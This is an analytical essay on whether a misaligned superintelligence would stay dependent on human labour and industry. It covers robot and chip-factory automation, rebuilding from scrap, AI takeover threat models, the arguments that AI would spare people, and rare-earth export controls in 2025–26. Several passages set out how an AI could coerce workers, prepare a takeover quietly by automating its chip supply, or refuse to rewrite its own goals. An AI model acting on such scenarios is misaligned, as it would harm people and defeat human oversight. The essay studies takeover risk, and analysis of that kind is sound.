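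Cotra points out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She suspects these robots are not very useful yet mainly because they have poor brains, which AI progress would fix. Lee also blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is harder for a machine than dancing. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited an essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no touch data to train robots on. Others reply that different sensors could fill the gap, as radar does for self-driving cars. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

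The number of working robots depends heavily on whether they can be repaired. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, each with motors that usually contain rare-earth magnets, and double their output every year. They will have made 10 million in ten years and 100 million in about fourteen, so a tenfold disagreement over how many robots an AI needs changes the date by only three or four years. But these totals include robots that have broken down. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted a week because none could be repaired, about 190,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted ten years, 100 million would be working. That difference equals about nine doublings, or nine more years of growth.

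Lee also expects companies to choose simpler machines over humanoids for most jobs. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task cheaply if a person sets a box of parts beside it, so companies will automate 95 or 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. Those people have to be where the work is. If an AI needs metal from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machine jams, and work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests around the world also needs people on site. Collier asked who would bother to automate thousands of obscure components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to code, write essays and converse together.

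Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many people AI would still need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only a few thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take at least millions of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them and she would like someone to do so.

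Lee argues that chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that a good enough learner could do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders whether it would be profitable, since salaries may not be what limits chip factories. Collier and Cotra answer that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and that America lacks people with the right training to run new factories.

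Lee's example supports Heninger's view better than it supports a 50-year forecast. It shows how dangerous it would be for an AI to remove the experts before learning from them. But in practice the experts will be there throughout, and their employers will want them to teach the machines.

Neither Cotra nor Lee is sure that robots are the only route. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and Cotra is reluctant to call this very unlikely. Lee points out that engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near building a mechanical bird that lands on a branch. He thinks machines that heal like a cut finger might take decades of work on a wholly new kind of technology. The possibility of such machines is the hardest part of either forecast to check, because robot sales would give no warning of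 their invention.

### Rebuilding industry from scrap

Both forecasts are about keeping modern industry going, but an AI might settle for much less. In a thought experiment from an online debate about AI takeover, everyone has died and a single AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, survives on one chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots that it steers remotely. It can run another copy of itself on each chip and panel the robots scavenge, and each robot they assemble from scrap gives it another pair of hands. The question is whether it could rebuild from there.

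According to one proposal, a superintelligence could manage without human industry. Solar cells work for 30 years. Chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, which is far longer than Heninger's estimate of five to seven years but assumes much gentler treatment. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain hundreds of millions more. Students have built crude, fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but it could choose a simpler method than people use. An electron-beam machine can draw finer patterns than an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine and is far easier to build. It is so slow that no company would fill square kilometres with such machines, but an AI with no competitors might.

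A sceptic replied that power grids would collapse within days and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. When reminded that the solar panel was not connected to any grid, the sceptic conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The remaining disagreement was over how much computing the AI would need. A few rooftop panels are enough to start with if one chip can run a mind as good as a human expert's, but if that takes a data centre, two robots cannot keep it powered and the AI will stop running when the grid fails.

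With nobody left to use them, the refined materials in every cable, motor and stockpile in the world would be available to the AI, and it would need no new mine for a long time. An AI small enough to run on salvaged materials would be unlikely to run short of metal. But it would have given up, perhaps for generations, the enormous industry it could have had by waiting.

### Robots in mines and chip factories in late 2026

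Cotra and Lee roughly agree that the main things to watch are the number, quality and cost of robots, and how far robots take over the making of chips and their inputs. By both measures, there has been more progress in mining than in chip manufacturing in 2026.

Driverless trucks are now common in large open-pit mines. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that there were 3,832 in July 2025, up 84% in a year and more than half of them in China, and forecasts nearly 5,000 by 2030. That forecast already looks too low, because two Chinese suppliers, CiDi and Eacon, have together equipped or shipped over 3,400 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*; Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*). In Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material at the Roy Hill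 iron ore mine (The Construction Index, 2026, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*).

Both sides can use these figures. The Chilean company Codelco introduced autonomous trucks in 2008, so the industry took 17 years to reach a few thousand, much as Lee would expect. But the number then nearly doubled in one year, which is the kind of growth Cotra wants to extrapolate. Hauling rock along a private road is repetitive work that suits a specialised machine, so the trucks are weaker evidence than a concept drill that the Swedish company Sandvik unveiled in September 2026. The drill has no cabin and, according to Singh, uses a robotic arm to change its own drill bits and replace its hammers. A machine that does some of its own upkeep would partly answer Lee's point about the person at the mine in Chile, though this one is so far only a concept.

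After mining, ore still has to pass through smelters, refineries and, for rare earths, long rows of separation tanks to become metal. Automatic controls can regulate temperatures and flows, but pipes corrode, pumps fail and furnace linings wear out. Repairing them is the kind of irregular physical work that Lee expects people to keep longest. For the metals with the most concentrated supply, processing may well keep an AI dependent on human labour for longer than mining does.

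Chip factories are already highly automated, with robots carrying wafers from machine to machine, but people still maintain the equipment, bring parts and look after the building. Samsung has set up a team to give that work to robots as well. The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, writes that the company plans to choose its partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the first target to be routine maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that Samsung is also working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on a common way to charge mobile robots.

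Humanoid robots have barely arrived in chip factories. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs it can do. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) calls GlobalFoundries the first semiconductor company to test the robot. The company has had more success with Spot, a four-legged robot. Two Spots in Singapore have made over 90,000 inspections beneath the factory floor since April, with a success rate of 99%, but people still fix the faults they find.

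If Samsung keeps to its timetable, robots will only be starting maintenance work two years into the decade covered by Cotra's forecast. Her forecast could still come true, because eight years would remain and she expects the AI steering the robots to improve enormously. But at the end of 2026, an AI that lost its human workers would also lose its chip supply, and the companies trying hardest to automate that work do not expect to install the first robots for more than a year.

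### What dependence would not prevent

This dependence, while it lasts, gives a far-sighted AI a strong reason not to kill everyone. It should also make such an AI careful with human industry in general. Collier remarked in the *Asterisk* debate that it is very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. An AI that ruined an apparently unrelated industry might unintentionally cut off its own supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips.

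But an AI that needs human workers does not need everybody. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers is about right, they make up less than one per cent of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI would indirectly depend on many more people, but many users of copper or magnets would not be among them. The AI could outbid those users for metal, as long as its own suppliers stayed in business.

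On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would depend on human industry for a time, but deny that this would restrain it. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they guess that it could "piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it took to develop something better. It would use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. It would start with the industrial civilisation that people had to build from nothing, and could copy itself in minutes onto every computer it could get.

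An AI that took over industrial machines would still need maintenance crews, who could walk out, but it would have many ways to keep them working. It could pay them, make threats, or bargain with governments, offering cures or weapons in exchange for mines and power stations. Slave owners kept control of the people whose labor they depended on. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

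A superintelligence would find coercion easier as it needed fewer people. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries are hard to threaten or bribe in secret. Cotra said in the debate with Lee that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

Later events have weakened Heninger's argument most on the question of whether an AI could prepare quietly. He expected people to notice if an AI learned to make semiconductors. They would, but they might not be alarmed, because chipmakers now openly pursue this as a business plan. Samsung has built a platform that shares data from its production lines with its suppliers as a step towards factories without workers. The headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) presents the project as a way to stop union strikes from throttling the company.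 A misaligned AI that wanted to escape the silicon leash could do so just by being good at the job its owners had given it. The workers' power to stop production, which now gives everyone else some protection, would disappear for commercial reasons.

Dependence also doesn't restrain an AI that fails to understand it. One of Heninger's readers worried less about a brilliant schemer than about a mediocre system that seizes much of the world's computing, power and communications without thinking through the consequences. Such a system would do terrible damage and keep running for a while, until it needed repairs and nobody was left to make them.

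## The view that there is enough for both

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still leave people their mines and refineries. It might come to want different materials, or find that buying what it needed took fewer resources than fighting for it. It might also care slightly about people and lose almost nothing by sparing them.

### Separate economies

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would leave human industry behind rather than destroy it or run it. The post describes an economy as a set of regions with goods, money and information flowing between them. A superintelligence would draw capital and computing power towards itself, do business too fast for people to follow, and send back little that human markets could use. The links would weaken until two economies ran side by side.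 The AI would move its machines into orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People would go on farming, caring for one another and making things, and to later generations it might seem as if superintelligence "never happened".

The AI would supposedly leave people's materials alone because it would value things that people don't. The post gives these things joke names such as "hyperwaffles", on the grounds that people today could understand them no better than a medieval peasant could understand blockchain mining. But the example fits the argument poorly, because blockchain miners buy chips, copper and electricity like everybody else. An AI that valued only exotic computations would still have to build machines to run them.

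Replying to readers, the author names three conditions under which separation would fail:

- The AI runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives.
- People hold some resource that exists nowhere else and that nothing can replace.
- The AI's goals specifically require it to consume things that people value.

The author thinks all of these unlikely, but an early shortage looks quite likely. A new superintelligence would start out on hardware that people had made. To expand, it would want more of the same chips, cables and motors until it had designed something different and built the factories to produce it. The author partly agrees, saying that people and the AI would want many of the same things while their technology was similar. Irreplaceable resources are less of a worry if "resources" means chemical elements, which exist on other planets too. But the term could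 also include working industrial plants, and people already hold several that an AI could not replace for years.

One reader objected that asteroids are harder to reach from Earth than the planet's own resources. The author answered that they are not that much harder to reach, and that people could make the Earth's resources harder to extract. The same reader noted that pursuing people's higher aims has still required vast amounts of farming and strip-mining.

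The author also argues that the Earth makes up only 0.0003% of the mass and energy in the solar system. This is correct, but nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium in the Sun. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so it holds a much larger share of the materials useful for building machines. The author suggests that if the AI did want a material that people use, people could give it up, for example by making planes from wood composites instead of aluminium. They would lose the metal, though they might still live quite well.

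Another reader could imagine an AI eventually finding sources of matter and energy so good that human supplies were not worth taking, but saw no reason to expect people to survive until then. The AI might first block out the Sun for one to ten years to gain computing power, then use that power to discover that it had no need to destroy living worlds. The author agreed that separation describes only a possible end state, that the transition would be "extremely dangerous", and that the best course would be to avoid building a superintelligence at all.

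The post warns most strongly against forcing a superintelligence to stay in the human economy, because it would then have to compete for the resources people value. But AI companies build their systems to work in that economy, so an early superintelligence that grew out of them would start there without being forced, and would buy from the same suppliers as everyone else.

### How little it would cost to spare people

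Christiano guesses that killing people would add only between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources, and this guess doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything unusual. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that the main disadvantage to the AI of sparing people is delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it by closer to a month than a year. If the resources it could ever reach shrink steadily to nothing over ten billion years, as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away, a month's delay would reduce them by about one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

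A superintelligence would gain so little from taking the materials people use that even a faint preference about people would decide whether it took them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, if the agent's score is proportional to its resources and these materials would add a billionth of the total, a concern for people worth a billionth of its score is enough to offset the gain as a reason for taking them.

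Christiano thinks a preference of this size is quite plausible. A trillionth of human resources is about $100 a year in total. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and would spend far more on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with room for a little concern about the civilisation that made it. But he adds that a slight dislike of people would be just as decisive.

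*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the available resources. It gives about an 85% chance that AIs which had seized power would have some small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they would have this motivation and that it would be strong enough to stop their industrial expansion from killing most people. It still expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over. Many could die in the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AIs win and a slight concern for human life would do little to prevent it.

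These figures are about keeping people alive, which is a much smaller concession than leaving them their industry. Redwood Research points out that preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, and that keeping them only as digital copies might take fewer than either. An AI with just enough concern for people to shelter them could take every mine and refinery outside the shelter. The argument that sparing people takes few resources therefore offers hope of survival, but little hope that owners of copper or magnets would keep them.

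Soares's essay assumed that the AI would be indifferent to people. He thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Still, he does not rule out that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes described the difficulty as a choice between galaxies full of computers plus one solar system with people in it, and the same galaxies plus one more solar system full of computers. An AI might prefer people to empty space and still choose the computers. Christiano's argument works for an AI that avoids harming people whenever that requires little sacrifice, but not for one that looks for the best use of each piece of matter, because people might never be the best use of any. Nobody yet knows which kind of concern, if any, training would produce.

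The other reason Soares gave for an AI to get rid of people was that they might build a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher in the discussion, answered that giving every person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person alive. This seems right for an AI with abundant hardware, but one short of accelerators could hardly spare billions of copies of itself to guard people.

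### When days count

Christiano's estimate does not cover AIs at war with each other, for which days matter. Suppose two AIs have equally many robots and factories, and each doubles its own every 30 days. One of them seizes a stock of refined metal that saves it ten days of mining and processing. It then has

2^(10/30) ≈ 1.26

times as many machines as its rival. Ten days are nothing to an AI that plans for billions of years, but 26% more machines could win the war.

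Two rival AIs would gain most from seizing stocks that neither could soon replace. If both had working smelters, a warehouse of copper would save them little time. A warehouse of dysprosium or gallium could save much more, because dysprosium requires separation plants that take years to build and gallium is a by-product of other metals. An AI might also seize or destroy a stock just to keep it from its rival. Both AIs might prefer to leave the owners alone, but each would have a reason to act first.

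Redwood Research makes a similar exception for AIs that cannot coordinate during an industrial race, if sparing people would require any one of them to give up a substantial share of its resources. It adds that an impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, although such an AI would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals.

A quick win by a single AI, which Soares expects, would shorten the danger but not remove it. Nobody can open a mine in weeks, so the two sides in a contest that short would have to use metal that was already refined, which could make human stockpiles more valuable.

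Peace between the AIs might not protect people either. Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that several AIs could agree to divide everything up and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Someone else pointed out that the colonial powers constantly fought one another while they conquered other peoples.

### What trade can promise

The best-known argument that trade would protect people is based on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

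Suppose a superintelligence wants ten tonnes of refined copper and ten chip designs, and people want ten tonnes of copper and two designs. The AI does both jobs faster:

| | Hours per tonne of copper | Hours per chip design | Total hours alone | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| People | 4 | 20 | 80 | 56 |

The AI offers two designs for four tonnes of copper. It now makes twelve designs and refines six tonnes in 18 hours, while people refine fourteen tonnes in 56 hours. Both get what they wanted and save time. Trade works because the AI gives up a whole design for each tonne it refines, whereas people give up only a fifth of a design.

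But the AI could instead take ten of the people's fourteen tonnes. It would then have to make only its own ten designs, which takes 10 hours instead of 18. Buying takes less effort only if theft would take the AI more than eight hours, counting any retaliation. Ricardo's law leaves out the effort of theft because it compares trading with not trading.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky works through a similar example with hot dogs and buns, and points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, because feeding them was not always profitable, and neither did Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

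His main example is sunlight. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and people ask it to leave a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the gap would cost the AI a fraction

(R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of its income. His billionaire's $77 is the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. Offering the billionaire a biscuit in return works only if he values it at more than $77 and can't buy one more cheaply elsewhere. People could likewise pay for their sunlight only if they used it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

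The same reasoning applies to mines as to sunlight. A mine's owners could keep it in exchange for metal only if the metal they delivered were worth more to the AI than what its own robots could extract from the same ground. That may well be true while the AI has few robots, but it would be much less likely once robots were cheap and good at mining.

Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system matters very little to the argument for coexistence. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive without using any asteroids, but one that didn't care would have a use for that power. He and Christiano agree that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI cares about people, but disagree about how likely it is to care a little.

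*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's law never applied to horses, because it covers parties who own themselves and can refuse a bad deal. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted each country to do the work it was comparatively best at, but the Portuguese might have gained nothing. Comparative advantage might therefore keep people working in a refinery they no longer own.

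*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that trade might not pay people enough to live on, even if an AI respected property. A refinery would not pay a worker more than a robot would cost for the same job. If the robot's solar panels needed less land than the worker's food, and the two uses competed for land, the worker's wage might not cover the food.

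### An AI that taxes instead of taking

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025), by an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes a stronger case that starts from theft. The paper considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of the zinc so that they don't leave.

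If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep them working. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it takes everything, *T* what it gets each year by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later year from people it has robbed, who no longer have much reason to produce. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what next year's zinc is worth to the AI as a fraction of this year's. It taxes rather than robs if

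δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With *S* at 10 tonnes, *T* at 4 and *s* at 1, the AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient. Thompson also warns that making AIs care only about the short term, a design some researchers favour for safety, could make them more predatory.

In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take the zinc. People can then produce only what they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc they haven't produced. He concludes that the AI could confiscate everything only if enforcement, escape and patience all failed at once.

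This is a good reply to the claim that a powerful, indifferent AI must strip people of everything, though life under such an AI might not be pleasant. In the two middle cases, people get nothing for the zinc they lose, and Thompson accepts that the AI might in effect be a slave owner who feeds and educates people so that they produce more.

The result depends heavily on *s*, which is low because people stop mining after they are robbed. Robots would keep mining. If they raised *s* from 1 tonne to 3, the AI would need a δ of at least six-sevenths to prefer taxing. At 4 tonnes or more, even a perfectly patient AI would not prefer taxing, because it would get at least as much from the mine without people. People could also no longer threaten the AI by withholding production. An AI that can do without human labour can still want the ore under a human town or the metal in the town's warehouses.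 This counts against Thompson's suggestion that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal because it would need nothing from people.

Trade and taxation protect people best while machines cannot do people's work. Sparing people takes a very small share of the AI's resources only later, when it has far more than they do. Robots might take over mines and refineries well before the AI had large supplies from anywhere else, and in those years people would have little protection from either trade and taxation or the AI's abundance.

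### An AI that stops wanting more

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, published in his economics newsletter Noahpinion, Smith (2025) explains why he is not very afraid that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes the part on resources. Smith argues that an AI that could rewrite its own goals might make itself perfectly content, and would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that having more of something would always make people a little happier. He suggests deliberately giving fairly capable AIs the ability to rewrite their goals, so that they could become content and harmless. He also sees people moving in this direction, since richer societies spend more on services and their consumption of goods has levelled off.

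However, an AI would judge a change to its own goals by the goals it had beforehand. An AI that wanted paperclips could foresee that a contented version of itself would make none, so it would have a reason not to rewrite itself. The trend in human consumption is also little reassurance about metals, since mines now produce far more rare earths than in the 1990s.

Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to doubt that every AI would be contented. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might create hard-working servants to save itself effort, and they could use as much metal as an ambitious AI.

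In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, February 2026), Smith is more worried than before, mainly because AI could help a terrorist make deadly viruses. He still expects that an AI that controlled mining, refining, chipmaking and robots would see peaceful coexistence as a better long-term bet than genocide, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But rich countries have mostly kept the peace with neighbours that could trade with them or fight back, and people might be unable to trade with such an AI or fight it.

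His more practical proposal is to speed up the development of space, where computers and robots cope better than people, so that people and machines compete less for Earth's resources. Companies are already trying to put data centres in orbit. These would use no farmland or river water, but their chips, solar panels and wiring would still come from mines and factories on Earth.

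## The view that people will fight over these materials before any AI does

Governments are already competing for gallium, dysprosium and similar metals, partly because they want to build AI. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, argues that the contest over algorithms is turning into one over energy, land, water, chips and minerals, and that access to these will decide which countries and companies dominate AI. Van de Graaf, who studies international politics at Ghent University, wrote the article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, similarly argues that, for minerals, a wave of new export controls has turned a theoretical weakness into an immediate threat to economic security.

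Their evidence shows what happens when one of these metals runs short. Some of that would be the same if an AI were the buyer, although neither was writing about superintelligence.

### Export controls up to 2025

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the supply chains behind AI, attributes the idea behind these controls to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large country can turn its trading partners' dependence into political power. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025) recounts how China did this with rare earths in 2010, when it cut its yearly export quota by 40%, to about 30,000 tonnes, and briefly stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. The Mountain Pass mine in California later reopened and by 2020 supplied about 15% of the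 world's rare earth oxide, but it sent most of its concentrate to China for processing.

China's current export controls developed alongside American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The same notice banned nearly all dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite. Akimitsu reports that gallium prices outside China then rose sharply.

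On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven more metals, all of them rare earths, and for magnets containing them. The list included dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and scandium. Exports fell steeply that month. SCI's *Critical mineral export controls put supply chains at risk* (2025) gives China's share of sintered permanent magnets, the kind used in cars and wind turbines, as 94%, up from about half twenty years earlier. Carmakers had few other suppliers, and some cut production or stopped plants.

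The rules that China announced on 9 October 2025 added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and battery materials, and also applied outside China. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) reports that they covered products with even a trace of Chinese content. A German company that made a magnet with Chinese terbium might have needed China's permission to sell it to a customer in Korea. The United States had long controlled chips in the same way.

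The IEA estimates that these rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk in the car, high-tech, defence and energy industries. That is the value of the goods whose makers depend on the metals. The world would lose much less, because manufacturers would use up their stocks, find other suppliers or redesign their products, and China would presumably grant many of the licences. But the figure explains why the rules alarmed so many governments. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year and also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

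### The truce in 2026

The suspension did not cover the April licences. Exporters still had to apply case by case to sell dysprosium, terbium or yttrium abroad, so shortages continued throughout the truce. The Financial Express' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026) reported in February that suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were running short of yttrium and scandium, and that two had begun turning some clients away.

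Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026. The meeting led to a Board of Trade, which did not meet until 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). By June the two governments were in a new dispute. On 8 June the US Department of Defense added 80 Chinese companies, including the carmaker BYD and the technology company Alibaba, and 188 of their affiliates to its list of military companies. Two weeks later China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies and forbade anyone else to pass such goods from China on to them.

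Eight of the ten work mainly in defence. The other two are MP Materials, which runs Mountain Pass, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory in Oklahoma. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, a trade analysis that takes China's side, expects almost no effect on China's own magnet exports, of which the United States buys only about a tenth. It expects the two rare-earth companies to suffer more, because they rely on Chinese chemicals, processing aids and technical help. Losing these could further delay the Oklahoma factory, which is not due to start production until 2028. Even if the analysis exaggerates the damage, the choice of targets shows that China's government was trying to slow down the companies that would make its controls less effective.

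The United States has meanwhile been organising its allies through Pax Silica, a group it leads that aims to secure supply chains for AI. The group held a summit in Washington in June. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of this diplomacy, said in an interview that China's controls had put the allies on alert. Seth (2026) adds in *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths* that Japan, which had a separate quarrel with China, still faced shortages after exports to other countries had resumed. In July, TechNews (2026) reported in *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* that China had tightened its controls again, partly out of anger at the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

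A third summit, in Washington in September, extended the trade truce but made no headway on China's mineral restrictions, according to Fulco, in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. The one-year suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry extended it the day before, for only two months and without explanation. On 24 November the ministry gave the suspended gallium ban two more months as well, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to the American military stayed in force. Global Rift's *China's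 Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) makes the same point about the April licences. At the start of December 2026, the controls of 2023 to 2025 therefore stood as follows:

| Control | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
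| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, foreign-made products, battery materials | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Despite hours of public warmth, the meeting produced nothing on rare earths. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told its reporters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". The United States was holding things back too, and a new rule limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

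These events support the view that the contest has already begun, though "fight" is a strong word. Neither government has used force against the other, and neither is running out of deposits to mine. They have mostly used materials to put pressure on each other in disputes over other issues, such as tariffs, chips or Taiwan.

### What the controls did to prices

In the IEA's 2026 figures, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Traders would normally ship the metals from China to Europe until the prices nearly met, but they can't do so here because they need an export licence. The price gap is therefore a rough measure of how tightly China's government is controlling exports, and a poor indication of how much metal there is.

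Yttrium is the most extreme case. Manufacturers use small amounts of it in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and protective coatings inside chipmaking machines. Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported that the price of yttrium oxide in Europe had risen 4,400% since January 2025, to $270 a kilogram, while in China it cost about $7. By May 2026 the price outside China was nearly $1,100, roughly 140 times its level before the April controls, according to The Oregon Group's *Rare Earth prices surge as China keeps export restrictions*. Dysprosium and terbium oxide prices rose four- or fivefold over the same period, to about $1,450 and $4,500 a kilogram. Shipments of the three metals were still down by about half.

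A price does not usually rise 140-fold when supply halves, but it can if buyers need very little of the material and have no substitute, because hardly any of them will then buy less as the price rises. Competing engine makers that need yttrium for a coating will all pay almost anything for it.

The number of mineral products under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023, and other countries are restricting exports too. The Democratic Republic of Congo's limits on cobalt exports were the main reason the metal's price rose by about 130%, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique have restricted trade in lithium and graphite. The price of tungsten rose sixfold amid new controls and growing demand.

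The best reason to expect the contest to ease is that protection would be cheap. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling eleven high-risk materials, for all the countries that depend on a dominant supplier, at under $900 million a year, a tiny fraction of the value of the production at risk. But stockpiles run out, and governments that all start buying at once will temporarily worsen the shortage. Klimek and colleagues also cite a projection that China will still refine over 85% of the world's rare earths in 2040.

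### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the conflict in the Middle East caused a shortage of materials, although it was not fought over them. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Most attention went to oil and gas, but the IEA also describes considerable effects on aluminium, helium and sulphur.

The Middle East produces about 8% of the world's aluminium, and several smelters there had to cut their output when the market was already tight. Helium comes mostly from natural gas, and Qatar is one of the few large exporters. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers during production, and hospitals use it to cool the magnets in MRI scanners, so the two compete for it in a shortage, even though it is not a rare earth.

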